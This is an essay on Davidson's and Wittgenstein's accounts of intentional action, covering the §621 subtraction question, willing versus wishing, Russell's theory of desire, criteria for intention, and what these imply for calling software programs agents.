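# Davidson and Wittgenstein on intentional action, and what each implies for crediting artificial systems with agency

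## Raising an arm and an arm going up

The philosophy of action studies the difference between what people do and what merely happens to them. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) held that a person acts intentionally when a belief and a desire cause her movement in the right way. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) examined how people use words such as "wish", "will" and "intend", and how they judge when those words apply. Computer programs now book rooms, send messages and cancel appointments, and the two philosophers' views suggest different answers to whether such programs are acting.

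Much of the modern debate starts from a remark in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953, §621). When a person raises her arm, her arm goes up. Wittgenstein asks what is left over if we subtract the fact that her arm goes up from the fact that she raises it.

### Two ways of taking the question

Most readers take the question as a request for a missing ingredient. An arm can go up without anyone raising it. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker (2005), replying to a member of the public, imagined falling into water that pushes the arm up, or a strong person grabbing the arm and lifting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* gives the example of a sleeper whose arm jerks because someone tickles him. If in these cases an arm merely goes up, then raising an arm must be that plus something else, and philosophers ought to be able to say what.

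Baker's own answer is that the difference is mental. A person raises her arm only if she wants, decides or intends to, and the wanting, deciding or intending must be her own. If a hypnotist intends her arm to rise and it does, she still has not raised it. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume gave similar answers earlier, in terms of desires, volitions or acts of will. Audi says in *Wittgenstein's Subtraction Question* that the plausible answers since the 1950s have been broadly causal, though he finds the most obvious one, that an intention causes the movement, too simple as it stands.

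Other readers think the question should be rejected. According to *Remarks on the "Thickness" of Action Description* (2022), it comes from an imagined interlocutor and rests on what Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake, like that of a visitor who has seen all the colleges and asks where the university is. On this view, we can say that she willed or intended the movement if we only mean to distinguish voluntary movements from involuntary ones. Philosophers go wrong when they take "willed" or "intended" to name a further mental act that precedes or accompanies the movement. If willing is itself something she does, then presumably it takes another act of willing to make it a doing rather than a mere happening, and so on without end.

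The regress is a good argument against an ingredient that is itself something a person does. It does not obviously apply to Davidson's account, because beliefs and desires are states a person is in, and nobody performs a desire. Rejecting the causal answer as well therefore requires a different objection, and the most promising target is the subtraction. Baker points out that a person cannot raise her arm without its going up, though it can go up without her raising it. Sometimes we can infer a remainder from such a difference, as when we subtract the price before tax from the price after tax and are left with the tax. But everything red is coloured and plenty of coloured things are not red, yet no separate ingredient turns a merely coloured thing into a red one. The two ways of reading §621 differ over which of these cases raising an arm resembles, and the example of tickled sleepers does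 not settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics call the first view, on which there is a remainder, "additive" or "decompositional", and that a number of them expect any account built on it to fail.

As a reading of Wittgenstein, the refusal seems to me-free observers of the text the likelier one,

 or, to say it properly, the refusal fits the surrounding remarks better, though the text is less decisive than its defenders suggest. In §611 and §615 Wittgenstein puts the words he means to examine inside quotation marks, and the question in §621 stands without any. On the other hand, he follows it at once by asking whether the feelings of movement in the arm are the willing, and the remarks on either side turn away a wish and an effort as candidates. A man who wanted the ingredient supplied would hardly go on like that. Still, a question can be a good one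 even if the person who made it famous distrusted it.

### Events, actions, reasons and causes

An event is something that happens at a certain time and lasts a certain time, such as a thunderstorm or the 1992 Olympics. A bodily movement like an arm's going up is an event, and so is a hiccup. An action is something that somebody does. Glock (2014) explains in *Reasons for Action* that philosophers usually count actions as events too, though some dissenters, including Georg Henrik von Wright, took from Wittgenstein the idea that actions belong in a category of their own.

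Actions can be contrasted with several other kinds of event. When a driver brakes for a child, her braking is an action. The seat belt digging into her shoulder is something that happens to her. She also spills her coffee over the passenger seat, which she causes without meaning to. She blinks too, and whether an automatic reaction like this counts as an action depends on how strictly one uses the word.

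A cause is what brings an event about, as the water brings about the rising of the arm. A reason, in the sense used here, is what a person sees as counting in favor of what she does. A student raises her arm in a lecture because she has a question. We use "because" to give both causes and reasons, and Davidson disagrees with Wittgenstein's followers about whether the student's reason is also a cause of her arm going up.

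"Reason" is also ambiguous. It can mean what the student believes (that the lecturer skipped a step) or her state of believing it and wanting to hear the step explained. Glock thinks the real conflict is over which of these a reason is. Davidson officially takes reasons to be states of believing and desiring, while the opposing view takes them to be what the person believes or desires, which is usually not something mental.

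In an example of Davidson's, a man comes home and flips a switch, which turns on the light and also alerts a burglar he doesn't know is there. Davidson counts this as a single action with three descriptions. The man flips the switch and turns on the light intentionally, but he does not alert the burglar intentionally. An action is therefore intentional *under a description*, and the question "Did he do it intentionally?" can be answered only once a description is specified.

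### Three uses of "intention"

Davidson took that point from Elizabeth Anscombe, Wittgenstein's pupil and translator. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, had argued that a person can be aware of his action when it is described in one way but unaware of it when it is described in another. Her book begins by separating three ways in which people speak of intention:

- Someone still in her armchair says "I'm going for a walk". She expresses an intention for the future.
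- She is out walking, and walking is something she is doing intentionally.
- She walks to the shop in order to buy milk. Buying milk is the intention with which she walks. (Anscombe's table of contents calls this "intention in acting".)

Intending to act, acting intentionally, and acting with a further intention are distinct. A person can intend to take a walk and never take it, and a person can drum her fingers intentionally with no further end in view. Philosophers often treat the first as a matter of *having* an intention and then ask which of the three explains the others. *Anscombe on the Expression of Intention* points out that Anscombe's own heading is the *expression* of intention, which is what someone says. The difference matters for programs that constantly produce statements of intention.

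Anscombe connects the uses through the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. Intentional actions are those to which this question applies. It does not apply if the agent replies "I did not know I was doing that", but it does if the reply is "For no particular reason", which counts as an answer. She also denied that calling an action intentional mentions an extra feature present when it is performed, so she is among those who reject the subtraction.

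Her best-known case is a man at a pump. He moves his arm up and down, and in doing so he pumps water, refills a house's supply, and poisons the people who live there. Each later description gives his intention in doing what the previous one describes. He moves his arm to pump, pumps to refill the supply, and refills it to poison them. In a variant of the case, he knows that the water will poison them, but says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. Anscombe holds that this reply is not one of the answers that mark an action as intentional. She then asks whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying what they are.

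### Who wrote what, and when

Wittgenstein returned to Cambridge and to philosophy in January 1929. Between 1933 and 1935 he dictated to his students the notes known as the *Blue and Brown Books*. *Two Orders of Things* reports that commentators find a firm separation of reasons from causes in his work from the 1930s onwards. The latest remarks in the *Investigations* come from manuscripts of June 1945. He probably dictated the final typescript in the academic year 1945–46, and he continued to alter it by hand. Anscombe and Rush Rhees, two of his literary executors, published it in 1953, two years after his death.

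By then Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) had attacked the idea of inner acts of will behind outer movements. Anscombe's *Intention* appeared in 1957, as did the first volumes of *Studies in Philosophical Psychology*, a series of short monographs that Davidson later called "small red books". The series included A. I. Melden's *Free Action* (1961) and Anthony Kenny's *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963). Many of these writers held that giving a person's reason means making sense of what she did, and that this differs from naming a cause. Glock describes such views as dominant in the 1950s and early 1960s, above all in Britain.

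Davidson replied in 1963 with "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which defended what he called the "ancient – and commonsense – position" that explaining an action by the agent's reason is a kind of causal explanation. In a footnote, he listed Ryle, Anscombe, Stuart Hampshire, several others and most of the red books as opponents. Sandis (2015) argues in *One Fell Swoop* that this lumped together authors who disagreed sharply with one another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Ryle and Anscombe did not clearly hold everything Davidson attacked. The essay succeeded anyway, and many philosophers now regard its conclusion as a truism.

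Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" appeared twelve years after Wittgenstein's death, so the debate between the two men is largely one that other people have constructed. Davidson had a theory of action, or at least the outline of one, while Wittgenstein offered none. His preface calls the *Investigations* "just an album", a collection of sketches that he had failed to unite into a whole, and its remarks describe how words work and criticize misleading pictures. Others have called what they find there a "criteria-based account", relying on remarks like §580, where he writes that an "inner process" needs outward criteria. A criterion is what counts, by the meaning of a word, as a ground for applying it.

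### What "it is an agent" can claim

The word "agent" is used even more loosely. Chemists speak of cleaning agents, and even a fire acts on the log it burns. Someone who calls a computer program an agent probably means more than that, but could mean at least three things.

He may mean that it is useful to talk *as if* it had aims. When drivers say that the satnav wants them to turn left, everyone understands and the car goes the right way, but nobody has to believe that the satnav really wants anything.

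A stronger claim is that the program pursues goals, meaning that its behaviour tends towards some outcome and changes when an obstacle gets in the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird as examples of creatures that act in a sense in which fire does not. This claim is about the system itself and can be false. A recording that reads out a fixed list of turns pursues no goal, even if it is convenient to say that it wants the driver to go left.

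The strongest claim is that the program acts for reasons of its own. To do so, it would have to see something as a reason for an action and act for that reason, as people do when they telephone a friend or protest against an injustice. Pursuing a goal may not be enough. Even the cat is a disputed case. Glock reports that Davidson denied thoughts to animals without language, while Wittgenstein allowed them simple beliefs, desires and intentions of the kind that show in their behaviour.

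Suppose an office assistant program cancels a 3 p.m. meeting. The program is built on a language model, a system that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Its records show that the room is double-booked and that the organiser is ill. It writes that it cancelled the meeting because she is ill. The cancellation leaves a visiting client waiting in the lobby.

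## Wittgenstein on wishing and willing

Whether the office assistant cancelled the meeting or the cancellation merely happened depends on the difference between doing something and having it happen. Wittgenstein's longest discussion of that contrast in the *Investigations* runs from §611 to §628, and the Will Project's *Ludwig Wittgenstein's Concept of the Will* reprints these remarks in English. His examples all involve people, and most are about their arms. He argues against two opposing pictures of the will. In one, willing is an experience a person has, and in the other, it is a pure act she performs apart from all her experiences.

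### An experience that comes when it comes

§611 opens with someone who would like to say that willing is "merely an experience" that comes when it comes and that he cannot bring about. An example from William James, whose *Principles of Psychology* (1890) Wittgenstein knew well, makes this thought more plausible. James described lying in bed on a cold morning, struggling to get up, and then finding that he had got up. Anyone who looks for the willing in such a moment will find at most some feelings and images, which seem to come by themselves.

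Scott, in *The Context of Wittgenstein's Philosophy of Action*, argues that Wittgenstein was responding to a debate among psychologists, not just to James. Wundt, Helmholtz and Bain held that willing consists in a feeling of innervation, a sensation that accompanies the discharge from the nervous system to the muscles and grows stronger with it. James denied that anyone feels this discharge. He held that a memory image of how a voluntary movement feels precedes the movement. Both theories place an experience before the movement.

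Wittgenstein asks what the speaker is comparing willing with. If I complain that I can't bring willing about, I need an example of something I can bring about, and the obvious one is moving my arm. I would not say of my arm that it just moves when it moves. I don't have to wait for it to go up, because I can raise it, whereas if my heart is thudding I do have to wait for it to calm down (§612). If willing simply came over me, and my arm went up only because it had, I would be waiting for my arm too, and the theory would lose the difference between the arm and the heart that it was supposed to explain.

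### Why nobody wills to will

People can bring about willing in a harmless sense. A man can make himself will to swim by jumping into the water, just as he can give himself a stomach-ache by overeating (§613). But the speaker of §611 meant that he cannot *will* to will. Wittgenstein agrees, because "willing" is not the name of an action, and so it makes no sense to speak of doing it voluntarily or of failing to. He is therefore describing grammar, the rules that govern how we use a word and so what it makes sense to say with it, rather than a human weakness.

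Anyone who ignores the point faces a dilemma. Suppose that a movement is voluntary only if an act of willing produces it. If that act is itself voluntary, the regress mentioned earlier begins, and nobody could ever lift a finger. If it isn't, it just happens to a person, like a hiccup, and it is hard to see how it could make her movement voluntary.

A defender of acts of will can stop the regress by declaring that these acts are voluntary in themselves. But he then accepts that an act can be voluntary without an earlier act of will, and he must explain why raising an arm could not be such an act. Ryle made this dilemma famous in *The Concept of Mind*. In §613, Wittgenstein rejects the first step, treating willing as one more thing to do, so he doesn't spell out the dilemma.

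Wittgenstein does suggest why the step is tempting. We imagine that a mechanism connects a cause to its effect, like two parts of a machine, and mechanisms can break. Nothing breakable seems to come between us and our willing, so we picture willing as bringing something about immediately, without any mechanism.

### Wishing an arm up

When I raise my arm voluntarily, I don't use an instrument to move it, and my wish is not an instrument either (§614). I could use my right hand or a pulley to lift my left arm, but I don't use my wish that way. This leaves open whether a wish or a desire could be among the causes of the movement, because something can be a cause without anyone using it, as when frost bursts a pipe.

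In §615 a speaker in quotation marks concludes that willing, if it is not to be a kind of wishing, must be the action itself and must never stop short of it. Readers can easily take this for Wittgenstein's own view because he once held it. Sandis (2015), in *Wittgenstein & ‘Friends’ on Action and the Will*, quotes the notebook entry for 4 November 1916, in which Wittgenstein identifies the act of will with the action and denies that it causes the action. Sandis compares this with Schopenhauer's view that an act of will and a bodily movement are one event given to us in two different ways.

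Scott takes §§614–616 to be a criticism of these earlier views, and the wording of §615 supports him. After the quoted passage, Wittgenstein grants its conclusion only in a much less interesting form. If willing is the action, then it is speaking, writing, walking or lifting something, in the ordinary sense of those words. He adds that it is also trying and making an effort to do these things. A man who strains at a rock that won't budge has made an effort but lifted nothing, so willing in this sense does stop short of the action. Wittgenstein keeps his 1916 refusal to put a cause called "the will" before the movement, but he drops the idea that willing is a single thing that could turn out to be identical with the action.

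In §616, Wittgenstein states the contrast with wishing most directly. When I raise my arm, I have not wished that it might go up, and the voluntary action even "excludes this wish". A patient whose arm is numb after an operation may look at it, wish that it would move, and wait. When she reaches for a glass of water a day later, she wishes nothing of the kind. But Wittgenstein notes that someone about to draw a circle may hope to draw it faultlessly, and that this does express a wish about how her hand will move. Her wish is about the part of the movement that she can't be sure of controlling.

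One could argue that the patient does wish her arm to go up when she reaches for the glass, and that the wish is just too obvious to mention. Paul Grice pointed out that a remark can be misleading and still be true. We wouldn't normally say of a man who has finished his dinner that he began it, but he did. Hyman, in *Three Fallacies about Action*, uses this point to defend the claim that a woman who moves her hand causes it to move. I think the same defence works here for wanting but fails for wishing. The patient surely wants to raise her arm when she reaches for the glass, but "wish", at least as Wittgenstein uses it, is for someone who is waiting for something to happen. So §616 separates willing from wishing but not from wanting, and wanting is all that Davidson's theory needs.

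### Fingers, currents and bells

In the next example, we cross our fingers in a certain way and sometimes can't move a particular finger when another person points to it, though we can as soon as he touches it (§617). Nobody is holding the finger down, so we are inclined to say that we couldn't *will* the movement, as if the will had to feel where the finger was before it could move it. But this doesn't explain how we know where to direct the will once we have the feeling. It treats the will as a second hand that moves the first, and we would then have to explain how the second hand finds its target. People learned from experience that the finger stays stuck until someone touches it, and nobody could have worked that out beforehand from the idea of willing.

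In §§618–620 Wittgenstein describes the opposite picture, in which the will is pure activity, like a motor with no inertia of its own to overcome. On this picture I can say that my body doesn't obey me, but not that my will doesn't, a remark Wittgenstein credits to Augustine. Doing itself seems to have no extension, like the point of a needle. That point seems to be the real agent, and everything we can see or feel seems to be only a consequence of it.

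This inner agent never fails, but that is no evidence of the great power it seems to have, because we have given "failing to will" no meaning. Wittgenstein replies that if there is no such thing as my failing to will, there is no such thing as my trying to will either. Similarly, nobody deserves credit for being where she is, because nobody can fail to be there.

The subtraction question in §621 comes right after this, which partly explains its appeal. A reader who subtracts the arm's rising from the act of raising it expects to be left with either sensations or the point of the needle. Later philosophers often discussed the question by itself, where it seems to invite an answer that names what is left over.

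Trying is another thing that might be left over. Wittgenstein says that people don't usually try to raise their arms (§622), and that someone who has no difficulty getting to a house can hardly try "at all costs" to get there (§623). Grice's point is a more serious objection here. Suppose an onlooker wrongly believes that a woman's arm is strapped to her chair and says that she will try to raise it, and she then raises it easily. He was wrong about the strap but perhaps not about the trying, since people may try to do everything they do intentionally. Even then, "she tried" may mean little more than that she did it, or would have done it if nothing had stopped her, and that doesn't give us an extra event before the movement.

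An appeal to sensations is even less convincing. In §624, a man in a laboratory, under an electric current and with his eyes shut, says that he is moving his arm up and down, although it is still. If we say that he has the special feeling of making the movement, then someone can have that feeling without making the movement. Wittgenstein next asks the reader to move an arm to and fro with her eyes shut while telling herself that it is at rest and that she only has queer feelings in her muscles. She will find this very hard to believe, which suggests that she was never inferring the movement from the feelings.

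In §625 someone explains that he knows he has raised his arm because he feels it. But he is sure that this is the feeling of raising an arm only because he is sure he has raised it. Anscombe later emphasized such knowledge, which she called knowledge without observation. It can be mistaken, since the man in the laboratory was also sure but was wrong.

Finally, Wittgenstein considers a man who decides to pull a bell at five o'clock (§627). We could say that at five his arm makes this movement, or that at five he raises his arm. If the first description were right, he could add "and see, my arm goes up", which nobody says of an arm he is raising. So one might say that voluntary movement "is marked by the absence of surprise" (§628), though Wittgenstein warns the reader not to ask *why* one isn't surprised. The remark would be a poor definition, because people aren't surprised by their own breathing,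 and a woman recovering from a stroke may be astonished the first time she lifts her hand. It works better as a reminder that we don't normally watch our own limbs to find out what they will do.

### What a wish is a wish for

What makes a wish about one thing and not another? Wittgenstein writes in §437 that a wish seems already to know what would satisfy it, even when that thing isn't there. He compares this with expectation. Suppose I see someone pointing a gun and say that I expect a bang. The gun goes off, and that was what I expected. Wittgenstein asks whether the bang was somehow already in my expectation and, if the shot is quieter than I expected, whether my expectation had a louder bang in it (§442).

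Suppose I am expecting a friend. I walk up and down and look at the clock. When he comes, a door opens and a man walks in. These two sets of events look nothing alike. They are connected because while I pace I say "I expect he'll come in", and we use the same words to report that he has come in (§444). "It is in language that an expectation and its fulfilment make contact" (§445). Similarly, an order seems to foresee its own execution only because we call *doing such-and-such* executing the order "Do such-and-such" (§458).

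On this view nobody discovers that getting an apple fulfils the wish for an apple. Philosophers call this relation internal, because anyone who says what the wish is has already said what would fulfil it. A dog begging at the table has no sentence to connect its wish with what would fulfil it, so the remark about language may seem too strong. But Wittgenstein also says that people express their wishes partly by nature and partly through training (§441), and the dog's begging could count as a natural expression.

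Wittgenstein also denies that "I should like an apple" means that I believe an apple will quell my feeling of dissatisfaction (§440). He adds that an event does not fulfill my wish merely by stopping my wishing (§441).

### The apple and the punch

Wittgenstein had in mind Bertrand Russell's theory in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), which tried to define desire by what animals do. As Griffin (2015) explains in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, a "behaviour-cycle" is a series of movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until it does, unless death, an accident or a new cycle interrupts it. Its "purpose" is the result that ends it, normally by leaving the animal quiet for a while. The animal desires that purpose while the cycle lasts.

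Russell wanted such a theory because he hoped to explain people in terms fairly similar to those we use for animals, and because he had learned from psychoanalysis that people are often wrong about their own motives. If they are, what they do may be better evidence of their motives than what they say.

In §22 of the *Philosophical Remarks*, Wittgenstein objects to Russell's theory that what we desire is whatever ends the desire. If I want to eat an apple and someone punches me in the stomach so that I lose my appetite, the theory implies that I originally wanted the punch. Griffin observes that Russell himself had used a similar argument in 1913 against William James's theory of knowledge. A man sets off to look for his dog in the next street and falls into a coal-cellar into which the dog has also fallen. He has found the dog, but he did not know where it was. If the dog weren't in the cellar,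 the fall would still end the search, but nobody would conclude that the man had wanted to fall into a cellar.

Russell could answer that the object of a desire is whatever *tends* to end behaviour of that kind, and searches for apples don't tend to end in punches. Griffin replies that this requires knowing which kind of behaviour to count. To pick out the apple-seeking cases, we must already know that the person wanted an apple, which is what the theory was supposed to determine.

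Baumann, in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, offers Russell more help. He distinguishes between a desire merely ending, being satisfied (which involves pleasure or relief), and being fulfilled (which means getting what one wanted). A Russellian can require that the desire end in relief, and that the person's own behaviour bring about that relief. The punch in Wittgenstein's example meets neither condition, so it no longer counts against Russell.

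But Baumann thinks a deeper problem remains, which an example from the *Blue Book* illustrates. We readily understand someone who says that he wished for an apple and that a pear has satisfied him. On Russell's theory this makes no sense, since if the pear satisfied him, the pear was what he wished for. Someone can also eat the very sandwich she wanted and be as hungry as before. Fulfilling a desire is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for contenting the person who has it.

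The punch example refutes the theory that a desire is for whatever ends it, and the pear example refutes the improved theory that a desire is for whatever contents the person. Contentment is still relevant, however. Baumann points out that it is very strange to say "I want to eat an apple but that won't satisfy me in any way", because rational people expect to get something out of it when their desires are fulfilled. He also notes that Russell needs some way to tell a behaviour-cycle from a thermostat regulating a room's temperature.

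Davidson holds neither of the refuted theories. When his man flips the switch, the content of the man's desire settles that he wants to turn on the light. We say what he wants by describing what he would be doing if he got it. If he tripped on the mat and forgot about the light, Davidson would not have to say that he had wanted to trip. In Davidson's account, the desire and a belief about the switch together cause the man's hand to move. Davidson thus uses causes to say which desire a person acted *on*, whereas Russell used them to fix what a desire is *for*. On what a desire is for, Davidson and Wittgenstein largely agree. One might still argue that a desire so closely tied to its object cannot be a cause of getting it, but that would take an argument beyond the apple example.

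### Context, or no answer at all

If sensations, wishes and inner acts all fail as answers to §621, perhaps nothing is left over. Sandis divides the philosophers who say this into two camps. One, which includes Davidson, holds that raising an arm just is the arm's going up with the right kind of cause. The other, in which Sandis places Peter Hacker and Severin Schroeder, holds that it is the arm's going up in the right kind of context. This second camp can cite Wittgenstein's later remark about movements "with their normal surroundings of intention, learning, trying, acting".

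Context matters to how we judge a movement. A raised arm is a bid at an auction and a request to speak in a lecture. But if a spasm lifts a man's arm at an auction, just when a bid would make sense, he hasn't raised his arm. A defender of the context reading will reply that the context includes what the man says afterwards, whether the movement startled him, and what he was in the middle of doing. That describes well how the auctioneer would find out whether the man raised his arm, but it is less obvious that it tells us what raising an arm consists in.

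Like proponents of the context reading, Sandis rejects acts of will and causal answers, but he complains that they call §621 a bad question that nobody should answer and then answer it. Their "movement in a suitable context" fills the same gap that "a movement plus a volition" was meant to fill. He cites the *Brown Book*, where Wittgenstein denies that all voluntary acts share one element that separates them from involuntary ones. Sandis thinks we should ask instead why we want to know on a given occasion. A doctor testing reflexes and a judge hearing an assault case both want to know whether a man moved his arm, but different things will settle it for them.

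The charge of inconsistency seems right to me. Sandis also believes that the question is absurd, but the charge doesn't show that. The doctor and the judge use the same word, and it is reasonable to wonder what their cases have in common, even if the answer is untidy.

Hyman thinks there is a good answer and that Wittgenstein missed it because he looked at too few examples. Hyman calls this a "one-sided diet", Wittgenstein's own phrase in §593 for a main cause of philosophical disease. In nearly every case in §§611–628, a person moves part of her own body. Such movements are mostly voluntary, because ignorance is one of the main things that stop an action from being voluntary and we nearly always know what our limbs are doing. A philosopher who considers only such movements can easily come to believe that acting and acting voluntarily are the same.

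Other examples show that action and voluntariness don't always coincide. If I tread on an ant without noticing, I have killed it, which is an action, but I did not kill it voluntarily. A child who lets her father carry her to bed is carried voluntarily, but the carrying is his action. These examples are awkward for §612, where Wittgenstein distinguishes the voluntary as what we do rather than what simply happens to us.

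Hyman takes an action to be the causing of a change. On his view, what is left when we subtract my arm's going up from my raising it is the fact that I made it go up. He rejects the absence of surprise as an answer, though he probably reads too much into §628, where Wittgenstein says only what "one might say". Hyman's own answer is true but modest, because it doesn't tell us when a person moves her arm and when it is only a spasm in her muscles. The wind also makes branches move, and he counts that as action. He also counts pulling up a blanket in one's sleep, though Buckareff (2016), in *Action, Knowledge, and Will*, a review of Hyman's later book, doubts that murmuring in one's sleep is an action.

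Buckareff reports a distinction from the same book that is more useful for comparing Wittgenstein with Davidson. A person acts voluntarily, roughly, when she acts neither from ignorance nor under compulsion, so she can act intentionally without acting voluntarily. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint does so intentionally, but it is at least doubtful that he does so voluntarily. Wittgenstein discusses voluntary movement in §§611–628, while Davidson's theory is about intentional action, so Davidson could accept nearly everything in these remarks and keep his theory.

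## Wittgenstein on intention and the criteria for it

Wittgenstein turns from voluntary movement to intention at §629 of the *Investigations*. Intending may involve no movement, since a man can intend to leave tomorrow while sitting still. Wittgenstein uses the idea of a criterion, which he had explained to his students about ten years earlier, to oppose the tempting view that the intention must then be something in the man's mind that other people can only guess at.

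### Criterion and symptom

In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein distinguishes two kinds of answer to the question "How do you know?" Suppose doctors define "angina" (here a throat infection, not the heart condition) as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus. A doctor who says a patient has angina because she has found the bacillus in his blood is giving the criterion. If she says it because his throat is inflamed, she is giving a symptom, something experience has shown to occur with the bacillus. "Anyone with this bacillus has angina" only explains the word, while "Anyone with an inflamed throat has angina" is a hypothesis that further tests could refute.

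Hertzberg's *Wittgenstein on Criteria and Practices* (2022) illustrates the distinction with football. The criterion of a goal is that the ball crosses the goal line while in play. Someone outside the stadium can tell from the roar of the crowd that the home team has scored, but the roar isn't what "goal" means. Criteria can also change. The criterion of death used to be that the heart had stopped, but in some countries the legal criterion now concerns the brain instead.

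In practice the line between criteria and symptoms often shifts. Wittgenstein says that doctors use the names of diseases without ever deciding which phenomena are which, and he doesn't think this has to be a fault.

Wittgenstein's other example is toothache. We learn the word partly from how people with toothache behave, such as holding their cheeks. If a red patch always appeared on the cheek when people behaved this way, the patch would be a symptom, and anyone who relied on it could justify doing so by pointing to past cases. But if we ask him why holding one's cheek should show toothache, he soon has no further reason to give, and Wittgenstein says that we have come down to conventions.

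The two examples don't quite match. The bacillus defines angina, so anyone with the inflammation it causes has the disease, but a boy who wants to stay home from school can hold his cheek without having toothache. Intention is like toothache in that people can fake the behavior that serves as its criterion, and the later dispute over criteria is mostly about how such behavior could also be part of a word's meaning.

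### Why an inner process needs outward criteria

Wittgenstein's remark that an "inner process" needs outward criteria (§580) appears among remarks about expecting, hoping and having opinions. He says that expectation is a state, but that to understand what sort of state it is, we must ask what counts as a criterion for someone's being in it (§572). A man who watches a fuse burn towards an explosive is certainly expecting something, though he may be thinking of nothing in particular (§576). We can recognise his expectation from his excitement and the burning fuse.

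The reason for the requirement comes from an earlier example, in which someone decides to write "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation that he can't explain to anyone (§258). Nothing could distinguish his using the sign correctly from its merely seeming correct to him, so he has not given "S" a meaning. If "intend" named something that each of us could find only in himself, it would lack a meaning for the same reason. Nobody could teach the word to a child or correct her when she misused it, but we do both.

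This argument is about the word "intention", and it doesn't follow that every intention must show in what someone says or does. A man may decide to leave his job and die in his sleep before he tells anyone. But we understand what he decided only because people who make such decisions usually say so, write a resignation letter and clear their desks.

Logical behaviourists held that statements about a person's mind are really statements about what he does or would do, and §580 can sound like this view. In §307 an imagined critic asks Wittgenstein whether he is a behaviourist in disguise. He replies that he does not want to deny mental processes. Denying that remembering takes place would mean denying that anyone ever remembers anything (§306). He rejects the assumption that "remembering" gets its meaning by naming a hidden process, about which we hope to learn more later. He also insists that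 no difference could be greater than that between groaning in pain and groaning without it (§304).

Wittgenstein differs most clearly from behaviourism about intention in his account of what people say about themselves. If "I intend to leave" were a statement about my behaviour, I would have to watch myself to find out whether it was true. Wittgenstein thinks such words are more like a cry of pain, which doesn't describe anything and which a child learns to replace with a sentence (§244). A behaviourist could accept this and count the sentence as one more piece of leaving behaviour, but would still have to claim that a long enough description of behaviour means the same as "he intends to leave". Wittgenstein never claims that.

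### How a host knows that his guest is leaving

In §§629–660 of the *Investigations* and elsewhere, Wittgenstein says a good deal about what people go by in ascribing intentions, but he gives no list of criteria for intention. Hertzberg counts 41 remarks in the two parts of the book that contain the word "criterion", and intention is not among the topics he lists for them. In §§629–660 the word appears only once, about whether an interrupted speaker had already completed his thought (§633).

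Wittgenstein compares several ways of saying that one is going away tomorrow (§588). One man says it because his holidays are ending, another because the arguments for staying haven't convinced him, and a third shouts it at the end of a quarrel and thereby makes a decision. Their feelings may have little in common. Suppose a dinner guest gets up after a quarrel, fetches his coat and says "I'm leaving." His host believes him, partly because of what led up to the words. If the guest had said the same words during a game of charades, the host wouldn't have taken them as a decision.

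The host also relies on the words themselves, and these differ from a forecast. In §631 someone says that he is going to take two powders now and that in half an hour he will be sick. Both halves of the sentence predict something. He expects to be sick because of what he knows about the powders, but he has not studied his own habits and concluded that he will take them. Nor does Wittgenstein think it helps to say that he is the agent in the first case and only an observer in the second, because that repeats the difference without explaining it. He tells us to look at the thoughts and actions that came before each half. (Anscombe later developed the point in her account of practical knowledge.)

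Other people can still use both halves as predictions. Wittgenstein calls it important that we can often predict what a man will do from what he says he has decided (§632). He leaves open whether the words or the decision also cause the action, and suggests that physiologists might find out. Yet even the most explicit statement of an intention isn't sufficient evidence of it (§641). Someone may repeat "I intend to go away" only to mock the person who said it (§592).

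The guest's next actions therefore count too. If he calls a taxi and goes out to meet it, the host will accept that he meant to leave, but if he takes off his coat and pours himself some wine, the host will want an explanation. The guest may have changed his mind, so failing to do something doesn't prove that one never intended it. But if someone constantly announced that he was leaving and never left, without ever giving a reason, people would soon stop taking his announcements as expressing an intention.

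The guest's training matters in a less obvious way. McGinn, in *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention*, draws on Wittgenstein's remarks about understanding a series of numbers. One person writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and another, watching him, says "Now I can go on." The watcher may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or only felt that the series is easy. None of these is the understanding, because a formula can also occur to someone who doesn't know how to use it. The watcher is entitled to say "Now I can go on" because he has learned algebra and used such formulae before (§179). McGinn argues that expressions of intention work similarly, since they too tell others what the speaker will do and rest on his abilities rather than on evidence about himself.

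If the guest says he is going to drive home, it matters that he has learned to drive. When a four-year-old says it, she is probably playing. But the comparison has limits, because people can intend things they turn out to be unable to do. A learner who sets off for home and stalls at the first corner still intended to drive there.

### Intending to play chess

Some intentions also depend on a practice. When two people say "Let's play chess", they intend to play a game with many rules, but they don't run through the rules in their heads. Wittgenstein says the connection between their intention and the rules lies in the list of rules, the teaching of the game and the daily practice of playing it (§197). Playing chess, like giving an order or making a report, is a custom, and a custom can't consist of a single occasion (§199).

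In §200 Wittgenstein imagines two members of a tribe that has no games. They sit at a board and make the moves of a chess game, while everything that usually goes through players' minds goes through theirs. Anyone from our society would say that they were playing chess. He then supposes that they yell and stamp their feet instead, in a way that some set of rules would translate into the moves of a chess game. Now we would hardly call it a game, though the translation preserves every move. We were willing to call the first scene chess because we know the game, which the tribesmen do not.

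In §337 Wittgenstein describes an intention as "embedded in its situation, in human customs and institutions", and says that he could not intend to play chess if the technique of the game did not exist. An imagined opponent objects in §205 that intention is a mental process and so needs no custom, since two people could start a game of chess in a world without any other games and be interrupted before they finished it. Wittgenstein replies by asking how the rules that define chess would be present in their minds.

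Whoever invented chess presumably intended to play it before there was any practice of playing it. Wittgenstein allows that someone could invent a game that nobody ever plays, but he doubts that anyone could do so if mankind had never played any games (§204). The inventor of chess already knew what it was to take turns, follow rules and win. So intending to play a game can't require that other people are playing it now, and the last person on earth who remembered chess could still intend to play it.

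The chess example shows that some intentions are impossible without a background of shared techniques, but not that all are. Someone can intentionally run from a fire without any institution of running from fires. The example is also compatible with a causal theory of action. Even if a shared practice is needed for something to count as an intention to play chess, that intention may still cause the player to set up the board.

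### Why no moment contains the intention

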